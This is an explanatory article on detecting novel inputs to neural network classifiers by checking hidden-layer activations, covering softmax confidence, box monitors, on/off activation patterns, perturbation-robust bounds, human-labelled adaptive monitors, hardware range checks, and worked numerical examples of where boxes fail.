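# Novelty detection in neural network activations: boxes, other bounding shapes, and distance and density methods

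## What a detector that watches activations is for

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the categories a machine-learning system learned in training. It matters for neural network classifiers because they assign a class to every input, even when none is right. Some novelty detectors record the values that the network's internal units produce on familiar data, and warn when a new input produces values unlike those recorded. These detectors differ mainly in what counts as "unlike". The simplest rule checks that each unit's value stays between its recorded minimum and maximum, so it misses inputs whose values are each within range but unusual in combination.

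### Neurons, layers and activation vectors

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results together with an offset, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and no offset turns the inputs 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.3. It turns 0.2 and 0.7 into 0, because the sum is −0.6.

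An input has a different activation vector at each layer, which is the list of numbers that the layer's neurons output for that input. If a layer has 40 neurons, the vector has 40 coordinates and is a point in a 40-dimensional space.

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and the raw outputs of these neurons are called logits. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, so it always outputs one of the classes in its training data, even when the input belongs to none of them. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), the paper that introduced the box monitor, starts from this limitation. For example, a digit classifier that receives a picture of a letter returns a digit. It has no eleventh neuron for "none of these", and if one were added, it would be hard to decide which examples of "everything else" to train it on.

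### Why output confidence is a weak warning

The obvious remedy is to ask how sure the network is. Classifiers usually convert their logits z into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_r e^{z_r}},$$

and the largest of these probabilities serves as the network's confidence. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the confidence is 0.936. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using this number as a detector. The softmax threshold method fixes a value α, accepts the prediction when the confidence reaches α, and warns otherwise. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat.

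Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.997 without changing their order. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a growing factor makes the confidence approach 1. Beyond some distance, the logits change along a straight line and the gaps between them widen in proportion to the factor. Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help, since the gaps still grow without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded.

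For images, the experimental evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as a probability of being right. But in about 90% of random pairs of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher confidence. The method did much worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the familiar data. With a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the corresponding figure for weblog text was 61%, close to the 50% expected from chance.

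Henzinger and colleagues trained a classifier on three of the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing pictures, and looked at its outputs for 1,000 images of each known class and 1,000 images of a fourth class. The three output probabilities add up to 1, so each output can be drawn as a point on a triangle. At a corner the network gives all the probability to one class, and at the centre it gives each class a third. The familiar images lay in the corners or along the edges, and the novel images tended to lie there too. A threshold can catch such novel images only if it is very high, so the experiments used α = 0.9 and α = 0.99. Even then the method did poorly when the network had few known classes, and rescaling the thresholds did not fix this. (With two classes the confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so they rescaled 0.9 to 0.95.) They explain that nothing in ordinary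 training pushes the confidence down on novel inputs.

Information is also lost between the last hidden layer and the output. The Fashion-MNIST network had 40 neurons in that layer and, with three classes, three logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the 40 activations, so the activation vector can move in at least 37 independent directions without changing any logit. An input could be very unusual in those directions without affecting the network's confidence, but a detector that reads the activation vector could still flag it.

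### The similarity assumption

Every method that compares activation vectors assumes that, in layers close to the output, inputs of the same class produce similar vectors and inputs of different classes produce different ones. Henzinger and colleagues state this assumption and give a toy network with a hidden layer of two neurons. Four training inputs of one class produced the vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). Five inputs of the other class all produced values of at most 0.04 on the first neuron and between 0.27 and 0.39 on the second.

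Activations in real networks do seem to cluster by class. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) plots an image network's activations for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. The images formed compact clusters that matched the class labels. This is decent evidence, though t-SNE can make clusters look cleaner than they are.

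More importantly, the plot shows only familiar images. A detector also needs novel inputs to land somewhere else, which isn't guaranteed, because training rewards a network for separating the known classes from each other. If a network distinguishes cats from trucks by features that foxes share with cats, a fox may well land among the cats, and no comparison of activation vectors at that layer will then identify it as novel.

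### Familiar, novel, near and far

An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source. A novelty is an input that belongs to none of the network's classes. An input can be OOD without being a novelty. For example, if a network was trained only on sharp photographs, a blurred photograph of a dog comes from a different source, but "dog" is still the right answer. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts such images as in-distribution, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. The OOD images in its benchmark are therefore meant to be novelties too.

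Benchmarks label OOD data near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly differ from it. The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by content. Near-OOD images show different things from the training images, and far-OOD images also differ obviously in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of bottles and apples are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. This distinction is harder to make for ImageNet, whose photographs span 1,000 very diverse categories, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD image sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD being harder to detect than far-OOD is therefore an empirical finding on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it follows partly from how the labels were assigned.

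### Scores, thresholds and errors

Some detectors return only a yes or no. The original box monitor, for example, accepts an input if its activation vector lies in a recorded box and warns otherwise. Most other detectors compute a score S(x), a number that is larger the more unusual the input x is, and warn when S(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The softmax method uses the score S(x) = 1 − confidence.

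Either kind of detector can raise a false alarm, which is a warning on a familiar input, or miss a novel input by giving no warning. A yes-or-no detector has one rate of each error. If the detector gives a score, whoever sets the threshold can trade one error for the other. Suppose twenty familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five novel inputs score 12.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30.

| Warn when the score exceeds | False alarms (of 20 familiar inputs) | Misses (of 5 novel inputs) |
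|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 19 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 3 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. In the example, a threshold of 19 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs (95%) and two of the five novel ones, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids choosing a threshold. The curve shows how the two error rates change together as the threshold moves. AUROC is easier to understand as the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, an interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel also give. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The example has 20 familiar inputs and 5 novel ones, which make 100 pairs. The novel input at 12.5 outscores 12 familiar inputs, the next two outscore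 18 and 19, and the last two outscore all 20. The novel input scores higher in 89 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 89%.

A detector can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR95. A second detector might give the familiar inputs the same scores but score all five novel inputs between 18 and 19. Each novel input would then score higher than 18 of the 20 familiar inputs, so AUROC would rise slightly, to 90%. But at the threshold of 19, the detector would accept all five, so FPR95 would be 100%.

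Neither measure depends on how rare novelties are, which helps when comparing detectors but can mislead when judging one in use. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, a stream of 1,000 inputs containing one novelty produces about 50 false alarms and at most one correct warning.

The original papers also differ in what they mean by "false positive". Yang and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an accepted OOD input. The definition of FPR95 above follows them. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so a false positive is a rejected in-distribution input. Henzinger and colleagues use the term for a false alarm, but they sort errors by whether the network's prediction was correct. A familiar input that the network misclassifies and the monitor accepts therefore also counts as a miss. AUROC is the same whichever group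 counts as positive.

### How OpenOOD tests a detector

OpenOOD is a public benchmark and code library for OOD detection in image classification. It tests detectors that read activations on a trained classifier with frozen weights. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet three times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the full ImageNet, they used ready-made networks, mainly a 50-layer ResNet. The detector can use the network's activations for the training images. It then scores held-out images of the known classes and images from other public collections.

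| In-distribution images | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SVHN contains house numbers, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. If an OOD set includes images of a known class, a detector that correctly treats them as known is marked wrong. For the CIFAR-10 test, the benchmark therefore leaves out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. The software computes the AUROC for each OOD set and averages the results within the near and far groups.

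Many detectors have settings to tune, and several earlier papers tuned them on the same OOD images that they reported results for. OpenOOD avoids this most serious problem by setting aside separate validation images, which for CIFAR-10 are 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet categories that do not appear in the test. Detectors still get an advantage they would not have in actual use, where no sample of the novel inputs is available in advance, because other Tiny ImageNet images serve as a near-OOD test set.

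Henzinger and colleagues used a different test from OpenOOD, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. They trained a network on the first few classes of a data set and treated the remaining classes as novel. Familiar and novel images therefore share their size and style, so a detector cannot succeed by spotting a change of style. Zhang and colleagues object that splitting one data set leaves few classes in each group.

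### Four ways to compare activation vectors

If the toy network assigns a new input with the activation vector (0.60, 0.30) to the same class as the four recorded vectors, a detector can check that vector in several ways. One family of detectors draws a bounding shape around the recorded vectors and warns when the new one falls outside it. The box is the simplest such shape, and the main alternatives are balls, octagons, rotated boxes and convex hulls. A second family checks each neuron separately and combines the results. Here the first neuron is 0.08 above its highest recorded value and the second is 0.15 below its lowest, and a detector can count such deviations or add up their sizes. Distance-based detectors measure how far the new vector lies from the recorded ones or from their mean. The nearest recorded vector, (0.52, 0.48), is about 0.20 away. Density-based detectors estimate how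 common vectors from familiar inputs are in each part of the space, and warn when the new vector falls where few are expected.

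## How a box monitor is built and run

The box monitor that Henzinger and colleagues introduced runs alongside a trained classifier, whose weights stay unchanged. Building one requires labelled examples, normally the training data, and access to the outputs of the monitored layers.

### Recording the boxes

The network first processes all the training inputs again, and the monitor collects each class's activation vectors at the watched layer. It keeps a vector only if the network classified the input correctly. Henzinger and colleagues do not consider this filter crucial, but it reduced misses in their experiments. A misclassified image probably produces activations more typical of another class, and including them would stretch the box.

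The vectors of one class often form several separate groups. If half of them lie near (0.1, 0.1) and half near (0.9, 0.9), a single box around them also contains (0.1, 0.9), which is close to neither group. The construction therefore divides each class into clusters before drawing any boxes. It uses k-means, which starts with k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

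K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, so the construction starts with one cluster and adds more until the sum of squared distances between the vectors and their cluster centres falls by less than a fraction τ. Suppose the sum falls from 100 to 60, 48 and 46 as the number of clusters goes from one to four. The reductions are 40%, 20% and 4%, so the search stops at the 20% step if τ = 0.3 and at the 4% step if τ = 0.07. A larger τ gives fewer and coarser boxes. Clustering is optional, but Henzinger and colleagues found that it can improve precision substantially.

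For each cluster C, the monitor then records the lowest and highest value of every coordinate,

$$l_i = \min_{v \in C} v_i, \qquad u_i = \max_{v \in C} v_i,$$

and the box contains every vector v with $l_i \le v_i \le u_i$ for all i.

The toy network from the previous section shows the whole procedure. It has two inputs, and its two hidden neurons compute

$$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2), \qquad v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2).$$

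The training input (0.5, 0.6) therefore produces the activation vector (0.38, 0.51). The logits are 1.1v₁ + 0.2v₂ for class 1 and 0.1v₁ + 0.8v₂ for class 2, here 0.520 and 0.446, so the network correctly predicts class 1. The nine training inputs, with one cluster per class, give two boxes:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (four inputs) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| Class 2 (five inputs) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

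### Checking a new input

For each new input, the network predicts a class and the monitor reads the activation vector from the same pass. The monitor then checks the vector against only the boxes of the predicted class. If one of them contains the vector, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it issues a warning.

In their slides on the method, Henzinger and colleagues run two new inputs through the toy network. The input (0.3, 0.7) produces (0.50, 0.51), and the network predicts class 1. Both values lie within the class 1 intervals (0.51 is the upper bound, which counts as inside), so the monitor accepts the input. The input (0.2, 0.3) produces (0.20, 0.24). The network again predicts class 1, but both values fall below the class 1 intervals, so the monitor warns.

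A third input, not in their slides, shows why the predicted class matters. The input (0.63, 0.535) produces the vector (0.302, 0.510), which is inside the class 1 box. But the logits are 0.434 for class 1 and 0.438 for class 2, so the network predicts class 2. The monitor checks only the class 2 box, finds the vector outside it, and warns. The monitor can therefore catch some inputs whose activations resemble those of a class other than the predicted one, but it misses any novel input whose vector lands in the predicted class's box. This can happen because boxes also contain regions with no training vectors, as the next section explains.

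### Storage, speed and several layers

A box over d neurons takes 2d numbers to store, however many training inputs went into it. The MNIST monitor watched 283 neurons. With three boxes for each of ten classes, it would store 2 × 283 × 3 × 10 = 16,980 numbers, a thousandth of the number needed to store the activation vectors of all 60,000 training images. Checking whether a box contains a vector takes at most 2d comparisons. Drawing the boxes also takes little computation, because each new vector only updates the running minimum and maximum for each neuron. Ordinary k-means needs all the vectors at once, but some versions process them one by one.

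Henzinger and colleagues cover several layers by building a separate monitor for each and accepting an input only if every monitor accepts it. Adding a layer can therefore add warnings, both correct and false, but not remove them. If four monitors each raised false alarms on 2% of familiar inputs, the combined rate would be between 2% and 8%, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

Henzinger and colleagues chose a separate monitor for each layer because clustering works worse as the number of dimensions grows. The alternative is to join the layers into one long vector and build a single monitor for it. With one box per class, the two designs are equivalent, since the long vector is inside the joint box exactly when each of its parts is inside the box for its layer. They differ only after clustering, when the joint monitor can detect that an input resembles one cluster in one layer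 and an unrelated cluster in the next.

### Enlarging the boxes

A box that fits the training vectors tightly will reject some familiar inputs that fall just outside it. The remedy is to widen every interval by the same proportion γ. For a vector v outside a box with midpoint m and half-widths r, the smallest enlargement that would include it is

$$\gamma(v) = \max_i \frac{|v_i - m_i|}{r_i} - 1.$$

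The class 1 box in the toy example has its midpoint at (0.41, 0.48) and half-widths of 0.11 and 0.03. The rejected vector (0.20, 0.24) is 1.9 half-widths from the midpoint on the first neuron and 8 on the second. The box would have to become eight times as wide to include it, so γ = 7. A vector at (0.54, 0.48) would need only γ = 0.18. The first γ is large mainly because the second interval is narrow, which is partly due to the class having only four training inputs.

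On MNIST with five known and five novel classes, γ = 0.09 was the smallest enlargement that removed all false alarms. Choosing γ this way requires only familiar data. But Henzinger and colleagues chose the value using the same test images on which they measured false alarms, so a fresh set of images would probably still have triggered a few.

### What the guarantees amount to

One of the two propositions the paper proves about the monitor is that it always accepts the network's prediction for an input used to build it. This is because the box is extended to include the activation vectors of all those inputs. The guarantee does not cover training inputs that were left out because the network misclassified them.

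The other proposition concerns a monitor that has converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge any box. Such a monitor accepts every correct prediction, because the activation vector of a correctly classified input from a known class would not enlarge the boxes and so must already lie in one of them. Therefore, if the monitor warns, the input does not belong to the predicted class.

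The difficulty is that nobody can confirm convergence from a finite data set, because the definition covers all inputs that might ever arrive. A counting argument gives a rough idea of how far away it is. Take n training vectors of one class and one new vector from the same source. Among these n + 1 vectors, at most 2d hold a record, that is, a value lower or higher than all the others on some coordinate. The new vector falls outside the box only if it holds a record, and it is no more likely to do so than any other, so the chance is at most

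$$\frac{2d}{n+1}.$$

For 40 neurons and 6,000 images per class, roughly the size of the last hidden layer and training set on MNIST, this gives at most 1.3%. For 283 neurons, it gives at most 9.4%. For the traffic-sign data, with about 900 images per class and 84 neurons, the limit is about 18%. Splitting a class into several boxes raises the limit because each box has its own minimum and maximum for every neuron. The true rate is usually lower because many ReLU neurons have a minimum of exactly zero. But the argument relies on new and training inputs being interchangeable, which is not quite true because the network's weights were fitted to the training inputs.

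When a converged monitor warns, the proposition guarantees only that the network's prediction is wrong. The input may still belong to a known class that the network has confused with another. The proposition also doesn't limit how often the monitor fails to warn when it should. For example, a box that contains every possible vector has converged, but it never produces a warning. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether box monitors detect novelties.

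### The 2020 experiments

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on four image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. They varied the number of known classes from two up to one fewer than the total, but reported traffic-sign results only for up to 20 known classes. Changing which classes were known made no significant difference.

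They used τ = 0.07 on the first three collections. The traffic sign collection had too few images per class for the boxes to stabilize, so they raised τ to 0.3 and widened the boxes by 10%. All times below are from a laptop with four processor cores.

| Images | Neurons watched | Clustering | Recording boxes | Checking all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 283 in four layers | 158.8 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s |
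| Fashion-MNIST | 602 in five layers | 198.1 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 826 in four layers | 168.1 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s |
| Traffic signs | 84 in one layer | 6.1 s | 1.3 s | 9.2 s |

The checks took 0.2 to 0.7 milliseconds per image. Clustering took most of the construction time, and Henzinger and colleagues expected it to become a problem with larger networks.

They called the detection performance remarkable for such a simple method. Combining it with the softmax threshold brought no clear gain. They suggest this may be because the threshold is itself a box monitor, with a box on the output layer that runs from α to 1 for the predicted class and has no limits for the others. Monitoring several layers helped most when the network was trained on few classes. With many known classes on MNIST, the last hidden layer was enough. They also tried balls and octagons instead of boxes, which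 a later section covers.

To simulate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues repeated the experiment after adding the known-class test images to the boxes. This necessarily eliminated false alarms, because the boxes now covered every known-class image being tested. The number of detected novelties often barely changed, apparently because the extra images extended the boxes into places where few novelties landed.

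These results are now mainly of historical interest. The images and networks were small, and the only outside methods in the comparison were the softmax threshold and a monitor that records which neurons are on or off.

### On/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes that earlier monitor. The monitor replaces each ReLU neuron's output with 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is zero, so a layer of 40 neurons yields a pattern of 40 bits. For each class, it stores every pattern that a correctly classified training image produced. It warns when a new input's pattern is not stored for the predicted class.

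Exact matching is strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few positions. The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance. If the store contains only 001, a tolerance of one position also admits 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and a tolerance of two, each stored pattern admits 821 patterns, including itself.

A pattern doesn't record how strongly each neuron is activated, so a pattern monitor can accept inputs that a box monitor rejects. In the toy network, all four class 1 inputs switch both neurons on. The input (0.2, 0.3) does the same, so the pattern monitor accepts it, although the box monitor rejected it. But a pattern does record which neurons are active together, which a single box does not. If two neurons were each active on some training images but never on the same one, a single box could accept an input that activates both,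 while an exact pattern monitor would warn.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often their monitor's warnings on validation images from familiar classes coincided with the network's mistakes. The MNIST classifier was wrong on 1.19% of these images. They did not test the monitor on novel classes.

| Positions allowed to differ | Images with a warning | Share of warnings where the network was wrong |
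|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |

Warnings became more reliable as the tolerance grew, but they caught fewer mistakes. The monitor flagged 69% of the network's errors with no tolerance and only 16% with a tolerance of two (the product of the last two columns, divided by the network's 1.19% error rate). The bottom row is based on about 60 warnings. For stop signs, raising the tolerance from zero to three cut warnings from 32.92% to 4.58% of images and raised the share of warnings that flagged a mistake from 10.13% to 54.54%.

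The main practical problem was storage. Cheng and colleagues kept the patterns in binary decision diagrams, graphs that represent a large set of bit strings compactly and can be searched in one step per neuron. These diagrams become unmanageable at around 200 neurons, so for larger layers they proposed monitoring only the neurons that most influence the class output. For the stop sign, they monitored a quarter of an 84-neuron layer. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to store patterns for a whole layer of that size, they ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes.

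On MNIST, the pattern monitor reportedly took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to run, compared with 8 and 2 seconds for the box monitor. But the 8 seconds match the time for recording the boxes alone, and with the 159 seconds of clustering included, the box monitor took longer to build. It was still faster to run, even though it covered four layers and the pattern monitor covered one.

Later pattern monitors did not use decision diagrams. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes detectors that compare bit strings directly by counting the positions that differ, and it reports that one of them achieved state-of-the-art results for its time.

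### Bounds that allow for small perturbations

Widening every interval by the same percentage does not account for how strongly each neuron reacts to small changes in the input. Cheng (2020) addressed this in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* after monitors on a laboratory race track raised too many false alarms. Small differences, such as changes in lighting over the day, triggered warnings even though the vehicle's surroundings had not really changed.

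His method allows every input coordinate to shift by up to Δ and calculates the lowest and highest value that each monitored neuron could then take. The box is built from these bounds instead of the exact activations. In the toy network with Δ = 0.05, the first hidden neuron can change by at most (0.2 + 0.8) × 0.05 = 0.05 and the second by at most (0.3 + 0.6) × 0.05 = 0.045. The class 1 interval grows from 0.30–0.52 to 0.25–0.57 for the first neuron and from 0.45–0.51 to 0.405–0.555 for the second. An enlargement of γ = 0.09 would have moved the second neuron's bounds by less than 0.003.

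For deeper networks, the calculation passes intervals from layer to layer. The resulting intervals contain every value the perturbation can produce, but they can be much too wide, because the calculation allows every neuron to take its worst value at once, even where no single input could cause that. Tighter methods need more computation. The perturbation can also start at a hidden layer instead of the input.

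If the widened monitor warns, every training input is guaranteed to differ from the new one by more than Δ on at least one coordinate of the layer where the perturbation starts. At the input layer, this guarantee covers little more than minor disturbances, because two photographs of the same scene can easily differ by more than a small Δ in at least one pixel.

On the race track, false alarms nevertheless fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten images a second, that would be one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports, without giving the rates, that detection of darkness, ice and a construction site stayed roughly the same, and calls the evaluation preliminary. Some other monitors in these trials had no false alarms but hardly ever warned.

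The same paper describes a monitor that combines boxes with patterns. The monitor divides each neuron's range into four intervals, gives each interval a two-bit code, and stores the combinations of codes that occur in training. With suitable dividing points, it reproduces either an ordinary min–max monitor or an on/off monitor. Finer divisions preserve more information, but, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* points out, the number of bits by which two codes differ no longer has a clear meaning.

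### Updating the monitor from human labels

All of these monitors stay fixed once in use. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) proposes active monitoring, in which a person supplies the correct label whenever the monitor warns, and the monitor learns from its errors.

A yes-or-no answer gives such a monitor little to adjust, so they replaced it with a distance. For a cluster with centre c and a surrounding box with half-widths r, the distance of a vector p is

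$$d_+(p) = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i}.$$

If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. It warns when this distance exceeds a threshold for the predicted class, initially 1. The calculation is the same as the enlargement calculation above, except that c is the mean of the cluster, which need not be the middle of the box. In the toy example, the class 1 mean is (0.40, 0.48), and the training vector (0.52, 0.48) has a distance of 0.12/0.11 = 1.09. The new monitor would reject this vector, so the guarantee for training inputs no longer holds. Only the largest deviation affects the distance. A later section discusses scores that add up deviations across neurons.

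If the person confirms the network's prediction, the warning was a false alarm. Once fewer than 90% of warnings are correct, the monitor recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold part of the way towards the distance that caused the alarm. The step shrinks as the class gets more labelled examples. For example, if the threshold is 1, the false alarm occurred at distance 1.5, and the class has twice the number of examples needed to learn a class, the new threshold is 1.25. If the person names an unknown class, the system saves the example. When it has enough examples of that class, it retrains a copy of the network to recognise the class and builds clusters for it.

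Lukina and colleagues started with half the classes known and gave each method the same limit on questions, between 1,960 and 11,280 depending on the dataset. The table shows the share of warnings that were correct. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes.

| Images | Adaptive distance | Fixed boxes | Softmax below 0.9 | Random warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
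| Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| EMNIST | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The adaptive monitor's warnings were the most reliable on four of the five collections. The fixed boxes did worse than the softmax threshold on three, although the 2020 paper, by an overlapping group of researchers, had suggested they would do better. However, the table does not count misses. On EMNIST the system learned 42 of the 47 classes with the adaptive monitor and all 47 with every other method, including random warnings. About half the inputs were novel at the start, which makes correct warnings much easier to achieve than when novelties are rare.

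In an extended version of the paper, *Into the unknown*, Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023) attribute the poor traffic-sign result to features that the signs share. Once the system has learned most of the signs, a new one may be very close to a known one. They also say that a single layer is typically the best choice for monitoring, although in the 2020 experiments several layers worked better when few classes were known.

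Their main addition is to retrain the network so that each class forms tighter clusters. The training objective combines the usual classification error with the distance d₊ of each training input, and it shifts weight back to classification when accuracy drops. Retraining hardly changed the share of correct warnings (0.82 on MNIST and 0.75 on Fashion-MNIST), but the system learned 42 of the 43 traffic signs instead of 37. In separate tests without human labels, the monitor's accuracy improved in almost all settings, mostly when there were several novel classes, and the network classified about as well as before. However, the method interferes with training, which the original box monitor avoided.

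### Range checks in hardware

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) applies the same test to only eight summary features. It monitors networks on small devices such as sensors and controllers, where memory faults or attacks can corrupt the network's weights. The features are the mean and standard deviation of the input, the mean activation and share of zeros in the first convolutional layer, the largest activation in a later layer, and three measures of output confidence.

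Each class has an allowed range for each feature. The bounds are quantiles rather than the minimum and maximum, so the designer can set the false-alarm rate in advance. A target false-alarm rate of 1%, split equally across eight features with two bounds each, allows 0.0625% per bound. With about 5,000 training images per class, each bound excludes roughly the three most extreme values. On 8,000 familiar test images, the measured false-alarm rate was 1.03%.

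The hardware turns the range check into a comparison of bit strings. Suppose a feature may lie between 2 and 5 for one class and between 4 and 9 for another. The circuit tests whether the value is at least 2, at least 4, above 5 and above 9, in that order, and outputs 1 for each true result and 0 for each false one. A value of 3 gives 1000. The pattern for the first class is 1-00, where the dash can be either bit, and the pattern for the second is 11-0, so 3 matches only the first class. With ten classes and eight features, the string has 160 bits, and the circuit compares it with all ten class patterns at once. The decision takes two clock cycles after the features arrive. In tests, the circuit's results agreed with the ordinary range check on every input.

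Sateesan and Dushku made 18 corrupted versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier by flipping bits in its weights, using only three random sequences of flips. Eight versions were as accurate as the original, and the monitor flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of their inputs, about the normal false-alarm rate. The other ten lost 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged at least 66.5% of their inputs.

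The monitor did far worse with novel inputs. When the intact network received house numbers from SVHN, the monitor flagged only 13.6% of them. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations between features into account, caught only 4.9% with the same eight features. Adding the average activation of every convolutional channel, for 232 features in all, raised that to 5.4%. According to Sateesan and Dushku, detection was poor because some ordinary CIFAR-10 images are hard to classify and produce much the same summaries as house numbers.

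## Which inputs a box accepts by mistake

A box monitor compares each neuron's value only with that neuron's own interval, so it keeps no record of which values occur together. If two vectors lie in a box, so does any vector that copies some coordinates from one and the rest from the other. Class 1 of the toy network has the training vectors (0.30, 0.45) and (0.52, 0.48). Its box therefore also accepts (0.30, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.45), even if no input of class 1 produces them. This makes little difference with two neurons, but two vectors that differ on all 40 neurons of a layer have 2⁴⁰ such mixtures, about 1.1 trillion, and the box accepts them all.

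Many of these mixtures are harmless. If the neurons vary independently, a mixture of two ordinary vectors is usually just as ordinary. The box accepts vectors by mistake when neurons are correlated, or when a vector combines high values from many different training vectors.

### Three test points

Three made-up vectors show how large these errors can get. Assume each neuron's activations, after rescaling, follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real activations are messier (ReLU outputs include many exact zeros), but the normal distribution makes the arithmetic easy to check. The monitor draws a single box around 10,000 training vectors. The smallest of 10,000 standard normal values is typically near −3.85 and the largest near 3.85, so the box spans about that range on every coordinate.

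| Test point | Neurons | Vector | What is unusual about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, independent | 2.0 on every coordinate | Squared length of 400, when ordinary vectors have 100, give or take 14 |
| B | 2, with correlation 0.95 | (1, −1) | 6.3 standard deviations from the mean along the narrow direction |
| C | 100, independent | 0 on every coordinate | Length of 0, when ordinary vectors have a length near 10 |

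All three lie well inside the box.

An ordinary vector has two or three coordinates above 2.0, but the chance that all 100 exceed it is about 10⁻¹⁶⁴. The squared length, the sum of the squared coordinates, shows how far A is from the training data. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so ordinary vectors have a squared length of about 100, with a standard deviation of √200 ≈ 14. The largest squared length among the 10,000 training vectors would be around 160. A's squared length is 400, which is 21 standard deviations above the average. Most points in the box are even farther away, and one picked uniformly at random has a squared length of about 494, because the average square on each coordinate is 3.85²/3 = 4.94.

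The two neurons almost always rise and fall together, so their difference has a variance of only 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.316. Each coordinate of B is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the difference between them is 2, or 6.3 standard deviations. A familiar input would reach a difference that large about once in four billion times. The largest difference among the 10,000 training vectors would be about 1.3.

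C has the most typical value on every neuron, but no ordinary vector has all of those values together. The training vector closest to the centre would still have a length of about 7.4. A warning for C is more debatable than one for A or B, because C sits exactly at the mean, and a detector that measures distance from the mean would rate it the most ordinary vector possible. But the network never produced exactly average activations on all 100 neurons during training.

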